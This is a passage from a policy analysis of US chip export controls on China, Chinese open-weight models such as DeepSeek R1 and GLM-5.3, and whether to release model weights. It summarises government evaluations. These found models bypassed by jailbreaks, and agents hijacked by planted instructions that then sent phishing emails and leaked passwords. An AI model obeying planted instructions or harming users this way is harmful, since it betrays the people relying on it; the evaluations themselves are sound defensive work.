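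DeepSeek's engineering gives this argument some support, since some of that work compensated for the H800's slow data exchange. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* defended the controls but accepted that Chinese companies had chosen this kind of research because it was their most attractive option.

Critics who argue that the controls backfired, though, would have to show that China gained more from the new methods than it lost by having fewer chips. CSIS gave three reasons to doubt that. First, American companies were also pursuing efficiency, and DeepSeek's parent company had done so before the controls. Second, China might have progressed further with unrestricted chips. Third, Nvidia could sell every chip that TSMC, its Taiwanese manufacturer, could make, so the chips that did not go to China went to other customers, most of them American.

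The comparison with an unrestricted China is guesswork, and CSIS went rather far in calling it "entirely possible" that such a China would already be ahead. The point about supply is more solid, and it also answers the complaint that controls deprive American chipmakers of revenue, at least while the shortage lasts. Lin and Heim added that if scarcity produced better AI, small start-ups would be leading the field instead of companies that had spent more than $500 million on chips. DeepSeek had also published its methods, so American laboratories could apply them on far more hardware. Scarcity probably influenced what DeepSeek invented, but there is little reason to think it left the company better off.

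### Whether the controls pushed China towards open models

Scarcity may also have affected how Chinese developers share their work. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people who cannot count on foreign chips and closed services put more value on models they can run and modify themselves. If so, American chip policy helped produce the Chinese open models that later worried American hawks.

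The researchers tested this on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, by counting how often developers "forked" a repository, which means copying it into their own account, usually to change it. They looked at the weeks around four American policy events: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, and the chip controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. For each group of developers they calculated:

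change = average forks per repository in a given week − average in the week before the event

Weekly forks per repository related to language models rose by an average of 0.143 among developers the study associated with China and by 0.012 among those it associated with the United States. On average, each repository gained about one extra Chinese fork every seven weeks and one extra American fork every 83 weeks.

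This is an association, and the policy events may not have caused it. DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024, within five weeks of that month's controls, and a strong new Chinese model would have drawn developers regardless of the controls. The baseline for the controls of 7 October 2022 is the week before them, which was China's National Day holiday, so activity was likely to rise afterwards anyway. Jin and colleagues also compared language-model repositories with other repositories. That would remove the effect of a holiday if the holiday reduced activity in both equally, but not the effect of a new language model.

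The way the study assigns nationality is a more serious problem. It counts forks made through hour 17 as Chinese and later ones as American. If the researchers used GitHub's standard timestamps, which are in Universal Time, the "Chinese" group covers 18 hours of the day, including the working day in Europe and India and the morning in New York. A worldwide rise in forking would then look mostly Chinese.

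The study also offers some evidence on efficiency. After October 2022, Chinese researchers pulled ahead of American ones in papers on subjects such as compressing models and running them on small devices. But the study compares numbers of contributions, not shares, so a country publishing more AI papers of every kind would show a similar pattern. Jin and colleagues also note that China was promoting open-source AI before the chip controls tightened. Their explanation is plausible, and other evidence may yet support it, but these figures could also reflect the general growth of Chinese AI.

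### How DeepSeek came to have good chips

Defenders of the controls had a simpler explanation for R1, which was that the controls had barely begun to work when DeepSeek trained it.

| Nvidia chip | How it compares | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | The leading chip when the controls began to take hold | Never legal |
| H800 | Calculates as fast as the H100 but exchanges data more slowly | Legal until October 2023 |
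| H20 | Far slower at calculation, with fast memory | Legal until April 2025, then by licence |
| H200 | Calculates as fast as the H100, with more and faster memory | Licences case by case since January 2026 |
| GB300 | A newer generation, Blackwell | Barred |

The October 2022 rules restricted a chip only if it exceeded limits on both its processing power and the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips. American officials expected Chinese customers to fall back on a weaker chip from 2017, and assumed that Nvidia would need years to design a better one that complied. According to CSIS, they did not know that Nvidia could weaken chips it had already made. Chipmakers build in tiny fuses to switch off defective parts. Nvidia blew some of these fuses on its A100 to slow its data exchange, and could then sell it to China as the A800. The H800 needed only minor redesign.

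Officials understood their mistake by December 2022, but the Commerce Department did not correct it until October 2023. In the intervening year, Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion, though that total includes chips little used for AI. CSIS reports that there was almost no demand for large-scale smuggling during this period because the legal chips were good enough.

Chips bought before a sales ban keep working, so the ban takes effect only gradually, as newer chips make the old ones obsolete. DeepSeek could still train V3 on H800s a year after their sale became illegal, and it also had its parent company's older A100s. Lin and Heim argued that if the Commerce Department had acted sooner, DeepSeek would have had to train on H20s, which have 6.7 times less computing power than the H100.

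That explains how R1 was possible, but it also shows that Washington has repeatedly been slow to close gaps in the controls. Reports that the United States planned to restrict high-bandwidth memory appeared in July 2024, and the restriction came in December, which gave Chinese companies about five months to stockpile it. TSMC made at least hundreds of thousands of controlled chip components for Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, before a January 2025 rule addressed the problem. Defenders of the controls could fairly say that each gap was a fixable error. But if Washington keeps taking months or years to fix such errors, any judgment of the policy should take the delays into account.

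R1 made one remaining gap in the export controls, the H20 chip, more important. The H20 was weak at calculation but had fast memory. Fast memory often matters more when a company runs a finished model, because the chip must read the model's active weights from memory to write each token. Reasoning models such as R1 write a great many tokens before they answer, which made the H20 more valuable. Lin, Heim and Amodei all wanted the government to restrict it.

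### How far a shortage of chips sets a developer back

Lin and Heim cited an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI performance has halved about every eight months. Twelve years contain 18 such halvings, which is a reduction of about 262,000 times. These gains help developers who are short of chips as well as those who are not, so a developer with less computing power can reach the same level by waiting. The estimate gives a rough rule:

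delay = 8 months × log₂(leader's computing power ÷ follower's computing power)

A developer with half as much computing power as its rival falls eight months behind, one with a quarter falls 16 months behind, and one with a twentieth falls almost three years behind. This rule holds only if both developers discover the same improvements at the same time and use their chips in the same way, which is never quite true. But if DeepSeek had a half to a third as many chips as the large American companies, as Amodei guessed, its delay under the rule would be eight to 13 months. He estimated DeepSeek's lag at seven to ten months. By this reckoning, chip controls can delay a strong Chinese model but cannot prevent one, and a delay of several years requires an enormous difference in hardware.

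DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, thought the controls hurt. In July 2024 he said that his company had never lacked money and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." CSIS also cites his claim that Chinese companies needed two to four times as much computing power for the same results, and attributes the difference to the H800. That explanation is hard to reconcile with its report that hardly anyone bothered to smuggle the better chip. Liang's general complaint is more credible than his estimate, since he made the complaint six months before the release of R1 made the controls a public controversy.

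Later evidence supports the same conclusion. In August 2025 the Financial Times, citing unnamed people, reported that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Huawei's chips, run into persistent technical problems, and gone back to Nvidia's for training while using Huawei's to run the model. In its technical report on V3.2, published that December, DeepSeek said the model knew less about the world than leading closed models because of a smaller training budget.

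The shortage was also visible in DeepSeek's service. After its app became popular in early 2025, it suffered long outages and temporarily stopped accepting new users. DeepSeek blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS thought a lack of capacity was much more likely. This limit mattered less because DeepSeek had published R1's weights, so Microsoft, Amazon and many others could run the model on their own chips. Hardware controls can restrict how many people DeepSeek serves, but they do little to stop people from using its models elsewhere. They matter more for work that has to stay in China, including military work.

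If the controls were having a growing effect, the gap between Chinese and American models should have widened, as Amodei and SemiAnalysis both expected. But CAISI estimated in 2026 that V4 Pro was about eight months behind, much the same as Amodei's estimate for V3. These estimates used different methods, and one came from a competitor, but they give no sign of a widening gap. They also don't show that the controls did nothing, since Chinese developers might have caught up without them.

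### Amodei's argument about millions of chips

Amodei had a larger prize in mind than a lead of a few months. His essay of January 2025 argued as follows:

1. Developers spend what they save through efficiency on training stronger models, so better methods do not reduce the demand for chips.
2. AI that is smarter than almost all humans at almost all things will need millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. It would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027.
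3. Several American companies would have that many chips. China would have them only if export controls failed, because its own chips would not be competitive soon and smuggling could not supply so many.
4. If China did get them, two powers would have such AI, and China might gain the upper hand by directing more of it to military use. If China did not, only the United States and its allies would have it, at least for a while. Because AI can help to build better AI, they might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one.

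This explains why Amodei thought R1 strengthened the case for controls. DeepSeek had used tens of thousands of chips, a number he believed the controls were never meant to prevent. He estimated that DeepSeek's reported 50,000 chips had cost about $1 billion. At that price, a million chips would cost $20 billion. He thought smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would find it hard to hide even $10 billion.

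The known smuggling cases are closer to the scale that Amodei thought possible than to the scale he thought impossible, though nobody knows how much smuggling went unnoticed. CSIS cited interviews by The Information with members of eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of sales worth more than $100 million, or at least $800 million in total. Introl's *BIS H200 Export Policy Shift* described a federal case in which investigators seized H100s and H200s worth $160 million.

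Amodei's claim about a lasting lead is the most speculative, and he offered it only as a possibility. DeepSeek's R1 had just given reason to doubt it by arriving four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model. Amodei replied that the short gap was a temporary effect of a cheap new technique. His forecast runs to the end of 2027, so whether the world will have one such power or two is still unknown. It is already possible to check his claim that only well-enforced export controls could keep millions of chips out of China.

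### From restricting the H20 to selling the H200

At first the government did what Amodei and RAND had asked for. In April 2025 it began requiring a licence for the H20, which led Nvidia to take a multibillion-dollar charge for unsold stock, as Jin and colleagues note. In July it changed course. Nvidia announced that Washington was about to approve H20 sales, and within hours its rival AMD confirmed that licences for a similar chip were moving forward too, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump lightens chip bans on China*.

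President Trump went much further on 8 December 2025, when he announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for such a decision for months. According to the South China Morning Post, Trump's reason was that the sales would keep American companies ahead of Chinese chipmakers by reducing demand for Chinese chips. The government would take 25% of the proceeds. It collected this as a tariff by routing the chips through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China.

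The rule followed in January, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption that licences for the H200 and similar chips would be refused with a separate review of each application. Exporters had to show that the sale would not reduce the supply available to American customers, that the buyer screened its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States had tested the product. The supply condition addressed a concern that CSIS had also raised, that selling chips to China would leave fewer for American customers. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge, said in the Bureau's announcement that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". By November 2026, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* had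 reported that Kessler pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

But few chips arrived. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries as negligible in July, even as more buyers obtained licences. This time Beijing was holding up the shipments because it wanted to reduce China's dependence on American technology. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company's American licence was understood to allow up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026).

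On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China. She did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of them in the previous quarter. That figure seems too low for the reported stock of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong. At Amodei's $20,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy 120,000, a fifth of that stock, and earlier deliveries had been tiny. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the stock as sold, or the estimate of 600,000, which came from two unnamed people, was too high.

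These events count against both sides in Washington. Trump's case for selling assumed that Chinese companies would come to depend on American chips, but their government refused to let them. Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, noted that even as the rule appeared, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, was saying that China was "rejecting" the H200. Amodei had claimed that only American controls could keep millions of chips out of China. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, and if each had the largest reported allowance, the total was:

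10 companies × 100,000 chips = 1 million chips

The United States was therefore willing to license roughly the number of chips Amodei had warned about, but Chinese policy kept most of them out of mainland China.

Amodei's view of Chinese chips has held up better, though not perfectly. Lin and Heim reported that Huawei's 2022 chip was only 1.2 times as fast as its predecessor, while industry leaders were tripling performance with each generation. Four years later, James described domestic chips as dominating the Chinese market. But import limits can produce that dominance even if the domestic chips are worse. Chinese internet companies still wanted the H200, and several had obtained about 10,000 each by November 2026.

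### Chips that Chinese companies use abroad

Amodei's figures concerned chips entering China, but a company can train a model on chips that it does not own or that are in another country. Brookings had raised this problem in January 2025. Representative Michael Lawler, a Republican, later told Congress that the export rules covered physical shipments but not remote access, so Chinese companies could rent American chips through the cloud. The House passed his bill to close the gap, but the Senate had not passed it by November 2026.

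The problem became a public scandal with Kimi K3. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, posted that Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers" and used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". Stan (2026), in *White House*, reported that Kratsios considered this a breach of American export rules. Kratsios also accused Moonshot of distilling an American model.

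Kratsios's post made two charges about chips. If Moonshot acquired GB300 servers, somebody almost certainly broke the law, because the United States bars their sale to Chinese companies. It is less clear whether using GB300s in a Thai data centre was illegal. In a rule on remote access written four months later, the government asserted that some earlier arrangements of this kind had already been illegal, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) called those assertions contestable. Kratsios also wrote "likely", which shows that he was inferring what Moonshot had used the chips for. He may have had intelligence that he could not publish, but his post included nothing that outsiders could check.

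If he was right, Kimi K3 is poor evidence that Chinese developers can do without American chips, since Moonshot went to some trouble to get them. The controls would also have failed to stop a Chinese company from using some of Nvidia's newest hardware. Hawks could take that as a reason to tighten the rules, and critics could take it as proof that companies would always find ways around them.

The Commerce Department tightened chip export controls with a new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, after another case had embarrassed it. The Justice Department was investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented out computing power in Southeast Asia, over suspicions that it had diverted Nvidia chips to China. Huang resigned in November after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026)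 reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused the Commerce Department of acting late on exports to the company. The department said it had opened its investigation in 2024, so by its account at least 22 months passed before the rule took effect.

Under the new rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold is 12 million units on the department's scale of processing performance, on which an H100 scores about 15,800:

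12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = about 760 H100s

That is less than half the number of chips DeepSeek used to train V3. The limit still applies if operators spread the work over several linked data centres, and operators who already exceed it for Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

The same rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion rule, which the department had declined to enforce since May 2025. The repeal left the United States without an export control written specifically for the weights of closed models, although by the end of 2026 it was regulating where Chinese companies could rent chips.

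### Who stayed together on chips

R1 did not divide hawks from safety advocates on this question. Shortly before its release, Amodei had co-written an article on export controls with Matt Pottinger, a prominent China hawk who was deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. Amodei had commercial and safety reasons to want Chinese rivals short of chips, since he runs a company that sells closed models and wants to limit AI's dangers. In February 2025, Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley wrote to the administration about the "Export Control Failures Revealed by DeepSeek Breakthrough", which they wanted the government to fix. A later letter against H200 sales, in the Senate Banking Committee's files, cited theirs.

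The opposition came mainly from Nvidia and parts of the administration. Huang said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Nvidia gains from selling more chips, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it. It is the argument from standards applied to hardware: if Chinese developers build on American chips, American companies keep the revenue and influence, and Chinese chipmakers lose their best customers.

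In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, who once ran American export controls, criticizes both sides. He says hawks assume that American technology will always be better, so they underestimate how much strict controls encourage others to build alternatives. Those who want to export freely ignore the likelihood that some of the technology will end up in China and Russia anyway. Reinsch sees no good way to balance the two risks and, like Brookings, prefers to focus on advancing American technology faster. The H200 episode partly supports his warning to the hawks, since years of controls had given Beijing a reason to distrust American supply. By 2026, though, relaxing the controls did not restore that trust.

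This disagreement divided the Republican party and the government. A House committee voted 42 to 2 for legislation on chip exports, and senators from both parties wanted a say over licences. In July 2026 Kratsios accused Moonshot of using banned chips. At the time, the Commerce Department was licensing slightly older chips to Moonshot's Chinese competitors. Trump said in November that he could understand both sides and suggested that his commerce secretary might have held back on Megaspeed to avoid a quarrel with China.

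Some safety advocates objected on different grounds, arguing that trying to win a race makes it more dangerous. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the risks of advanced AI, made this case in his October 2024 essay *The Hopium Wars*. He argued that nobody knows how to control AI much smarter than people, so the country that builds it first is likely to lose control of it first. He was criticizing the plan to win more than the chip rules themselves. But Amodei defended those rules by saying they could give the United States and its allies a "commanding and long-lasting lead on the global stage", and a Chinese official who read that would have strong reason to hurry.

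Safety advocates who support the controls can answer that fewer chips in China mean fewer developers near the frontier, and that a leader with a comfortable lead has time to be careful. The second argument depends on how large the lead is and what American companies do with it. The export rules do not require them to use any of it for safety, and with a lead of about eight months, a developer that held back its best system for a year of testing could expect a Chinese competitor to overtake it.

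## What safety advocates concluded about releasing model weights

A lead gives developers time to test a model before a competitor overtakes them. Safety advocates had hoped that withholding weights would also give everyone else time to prepare for a dangerous ability while it was available only behind a few companies' safeguards. R1 suggested that this period could be short, and advocates disagreed about how to use it.

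### What one developer's restraint still buys

Kapoor and colleagues proposed a marginal-risk test, which NTIA applied by comparing a new release with the open models already in circulation. After R1, those included a Chinese reasoning model that nobody could withdraw. An American developer with a model no better than R1 could therefore argue that publishing it would give a criminal almost nothing new.

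Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI researchers trained a version of it to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They compared it with existing open models, including DeepSeek's, and found that it added little to what those models could already do. That finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

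The argument is weaker for a developer that is ahead. Suppose an American company builds the first model that can break into complex computer systems, and defenders need ten months from that day to repair the flaws it could exploit. They can start early if the company gives them access to the closed model. Attackers get the same ability, without safeguards, as soon as anyone publishes an equal model:

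months of exposure = 10 − months until an equal open model appears (or zero, if that is negative)

| When a Chinese laboratory publishes an equal model | Exposure if the American company publishes at once | Exposure if it withholds the weights | Months saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| It already has | 10 months | 10 months | 0 |
| 4 months later | 10 months | 6 months | 4 |
| 8 months later | 10 months | 2 months | 8 |
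| 12 months later | 10 months | None | 10 |

After DeepSeek published R1, withholding an American model's weights gained time only if the model was clearly better than R1, as OpenAI's o3 was. With a lag of eight months, as CAISI estimated for V4 Pro, withholding the weights would remove four-fifths of the exposure in this example.

The example favours restraint by assuming that nobody misuses or steals the closed model and that no other American company publishes first. If another did after three months, the first company's restraint would gain only three months, however far behind China was. On the other hand, the example leaves out a drawback of publishing, since a leading open model could help Chinese developers build their next one sooner.

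Comparing each model only with the last one published can also hide a large rise in total risk, because developers can take turns releasing slightly better models and truthfully report a small added risk each time. Unless someone also compares new models with a fixed starting point, no single release will appear to push the total risk too high.

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, told the Guardian in the week of the sell-off that DeepSeek's progress would mean a closer race, which is usually bad for safety. EUISS, the European Union's institute for security studies, also warned that tension between the United States and China could lead to unsafe models. If Bengio is right, a shorter lag makes restraint less useful and more damaging to the company that practises it.

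### Weights that nobody can recall

Dario Amodei gave the best-known argument for caution in a statement for Anthropic in July 2026. He wrote that open-weights models may carry more risk than closed ones because developers can do little to guard or monitor them, and "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn". A company that withholds a model's weights can still release them later.

The irrevocability of a release is a good reason for the first developer with a new ability to wait. It matters much less to the second, because the irreversible step has already been taken. After R1, the argument therefore applied to models at the frontier, whichever country's developers got there first. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 made the same points about recall, monitoring and safeguards, while recognising that open models benefit research and people with few resources.

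Amodei wanted mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release. The tests would cover cyber risks, biological risks and alignment, meaning whether a model reliably pursues the aims its developers intended. He did not ask for a ban. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", and argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He acknowledged that such a ban would protect companies like his from competition.

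Mandatory testing could still keep some weights closed. If a closed model fails a test, its developer might make it acceptable by adding monitoring, but a developer can't monitor downloaded copies. Amodei did not say what should happen to an open model that fails. He also ranked misuse second among his concerns, behind the risk that authoritarian governments build more powerful AI than the United States does. He wrote that whether a model has open weights is irrelevant to that risk. The China hawks had much the same first priority, which helps explain why the two camps continued to agree on chip controls even as the argument about weights became more complicated.

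### Stopping the spread or preparing for it

*Superintelligence Strategy*, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published in March 2025, treats the spread of advanced AI as a security problem between states. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Wang was then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. The three expect major powers to deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. They compare keeping chips and weights away from terrorists with restricting the materials for nuclear and chemical weapons. They argue that the United States and China could cooperate on this while remaining rivals, because neither wants terrorists to have a pandemic virus.

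The comparison with nuclear materials is helpful for chips, which are physical and hard to make. It is less helpful for weights, because companies give them away to win customers, which does not usually happen with uranium. Hendrycks and his co-authors would need both the American and Chinese governments to stop their own developers from publishing dangerous models, because protecting an American laboratory from theft would not help if a Chinese one posted equivalent weights.

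Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and a former member of OpenAI's board, rejected this approach in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025). She argued that reaching a given level of AI ability gets cheaper every year, so governments would have to watch more and more people and computers to contain it. If the necessary computing power halves every eight months, as in the estimate Lin and Heim cited, a model that takes $100 million of computing to train would take about $1.6 million four years later, even if chips got no cheaper.

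Toner proposed using "adaptation buffers", the periods between when an ability first appears at the frontier and when it becomes widely available. During a buffer, which corresponds to the delay in the worked example, software companies can repair flaws, hospitals can prepare for attacks, and governments can tighten the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Developers would withhold a model to allow time for this work, a more modest aim than permanent control. If nobody prepares, withholding the model only postpones the harm.

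How well a buffer works depends on how long defenders need. Amodei thinks a capable model might quickly help someone turn a dangerous virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take several years even in the best case. If defenders need three years, an eight-month lag still leaves 28 months of exposure. Many software flaws can be fixed much faster, so advocates who worry mainly about hacking can trust buffers more than those who worry mainly about biological weapons.

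### How long the delay is

Government laboratories have measured the delay most carefully for hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which calls the delay "preparation time", tested two Chinese models, DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.2, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. It gave the models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged in difficulty from those suited to a technically minded beginner to those suited to an expert with ten years' experience. It also ran them ten times on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack on the network has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

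CAISI, the American counterpart, tested GLM-5.2 in the same month. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) combined results from many benchmarks into one score and looked for the earlier American model with a similar score. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the research organisation Epoch AI later applied its own cyber index to Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3.

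| Model | What the testers measured | Lag behind the closed frontier | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | All fields | About 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attack | Almost 7 months | AISI |
| V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

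AISI concluded that the lag had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it had measured for open models released between January and September 2025. That conclusion covers only models that did no better than the American models of February 2026. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had observed, and AISI warned that it could not predict from its figures how soon open models would match those jumps.

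The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Kimi K3, released that July, on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code inside the Chrome browser. The two institutes asked the model to build the most powerful attack it could from each flaw. Kimi K3 scored 32% on the test, which gives points for partial progress, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. But it never achieved the most serious result, running an attacker's own code on the target. The best American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

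On the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten tries. The institutes concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it a way in. They pointed out that the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real network should be harder to attack.

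Price matters too, since an attacker can afford more attempts with a cheaper model. AISI estimated that one long run on the network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus. Extra attempts help if a model occasionally succeeds, but not if it always gets stuck at the same step.

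### Weak safeguards and dangerous abilities

Public discussion often confuses the finding that Chinese models have weak safeguards with the finding that they have dangerous abilities. In the first government evaluation of DeepSeek, in September 2025, CAISI compared three of its models (R1, an updated R1 called R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. In the safeguard tests, R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around refusals, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

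The same evaluation found that the best American model solved over 20% more of the hacking and software tasks than the best DeepSeek model. A model that agrees to help with a crime but isn't much good at it adds little to what a criminal can do. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, instead drew a conclusion about nationality, saying the results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".

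His conclusion fits another of CAISI's results better. AI agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and handed over passwords. This endangers the company using the model, which can avoid the risk by choosing another, but choosing an American model does not protect people from others who misuse DeepSeek's.

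Safeguards on Zhipu's GLM-5.2 were stronger in some ways. The model refused most of CAISI's 30 requests with a plainly malicious purpose, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. CAISI also gave it 10 tasks that asked for working attacks without mentioning a malicious purpose, and it refused none of them. Security professionals build such attacks to test their own systems, so the task alone doesn't show whether the model is helping a defender or a criminal.

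GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did, and in more detail. CAISI didn't measure the answers' accuracy, so the result doesn't show that they would help anyone make a weapon.

CAISI acknowledged that people who run an open-weights model themselves can remove its safeguards, so refusal tests show those safeguards at their strongest. Good refusals still deter casual misuse and protect people who use the developer's own service. But a determined attacker is limited mainly by what the model can do, so capability tests matter more in deciding whether to release the weights.

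### GLM-5.3 and the end of a head start

Anthropic tried to create something like an adaptation buffer in April 2026. It considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release, so it gave the model to trusted defenders through Project Glasswing. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes the aim as helping to secure the world's most critical software. By Anthropic's count, the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, but each one stays dangerous until someone writes a fix and users install it.

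Zhipu, which trades as Z.ai outside China, announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. The company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, warning that the model was very good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, could not recall another Chinese laboratory publicly citing safety as a reason to delay open weights. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) listed Zhipu's protections as screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks; only the training is part of the weights.

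Zhipu gave selected security partners two weeks with the model, then published it under the MIT licence. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasted Zhipu's temporary precautions with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which make organisations register before using their most capable hacking models. The two weeks were useful practice for a more careful release, but far too short to repair much of the world's software.

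In late September, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) announced in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the head start was over. They judged that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, was strong at building complete attacks by itself. In their tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked against Anthropic's protected models. Twelve days earlier, CAISI had called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weights model for hacking.

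GLM-5.3 looks further behind on other measures. The security company Irregular found that the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, a record for an open model in its tests, but still trailed the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Barry measured a lag of six to seven months, which in August put GLM-5.3 level with the leading models of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. GLM-5.3 may have caught up in building attacks from known flaws while staying behind in the wider range of skills Barry measured.

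In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China wrote in a joint report that the assumption of a safe six-month lag no longer held, particularly in cybersecurity. The evidence supports this for some skills, but Barry's index suggests that the lag for hacking as a whole was still about six months. It is more doubtful that a six-month lag is safe, because that requires defenders to finish their preparations in that time.

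Nathan Lambert, who campaigns for American open models, thought the alarm was exaggerated. On 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights appeared, he pointed out that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Lambert took this as a reason not to ban open models. The lack of attributed attacks is fair evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but weaker evidence about the longer term, because investigators can take months to trace an attack and may never learn which model an attacker ran on a private machine.

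Over several days in late September and early October, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House Homeland Security Committee cited public reports that the attacker used an open-source hacking tool from China powered by a model from the older DeepSeek family. If those reports are right, an open model did not need to match Mythos Preview to be useful in a serious attack. The reports do not show how much the model helped, which depends on whether the attacker could have succeeded with other tools.

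### Safeguards that stay in the weights

Many of these problems would be smaller if people could not remove a model's safeguards after its weights were published. Training a model to refuse leaves the dangerous knowledge in place, and further training can make it accessible again. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to publish models without that knowledge. They can remove material on dangerous viruses from the training data, or confine such knowledge to a separate part of the network, which the developer deletes before publishing. Amodei pointed to research on the second method, by Anthropic and the company AE Studio, as a promising way to make open models safer.

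Such methods seem better suited to biology than to hacking. A developer can remove a specialised area of virology from a model without making it much worse at most of what customers pay for. But finding and exploiting software flaws draws on the same skills as writing and repairing software, so removing those skills would ruin the model's ability to program. This is a problem for advocates because the tests show open models improving fastest at hacking. Still, if biological risks need the longest preparation, a method that worked only for biology would be valuable.

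A safeguard would also need to spread beyond the companies that invent it. A Chinese developer has no obligation to use an American safeguard, but might choose to if it cost little and customers did not notice the difference.

### Whether openness helps defenders

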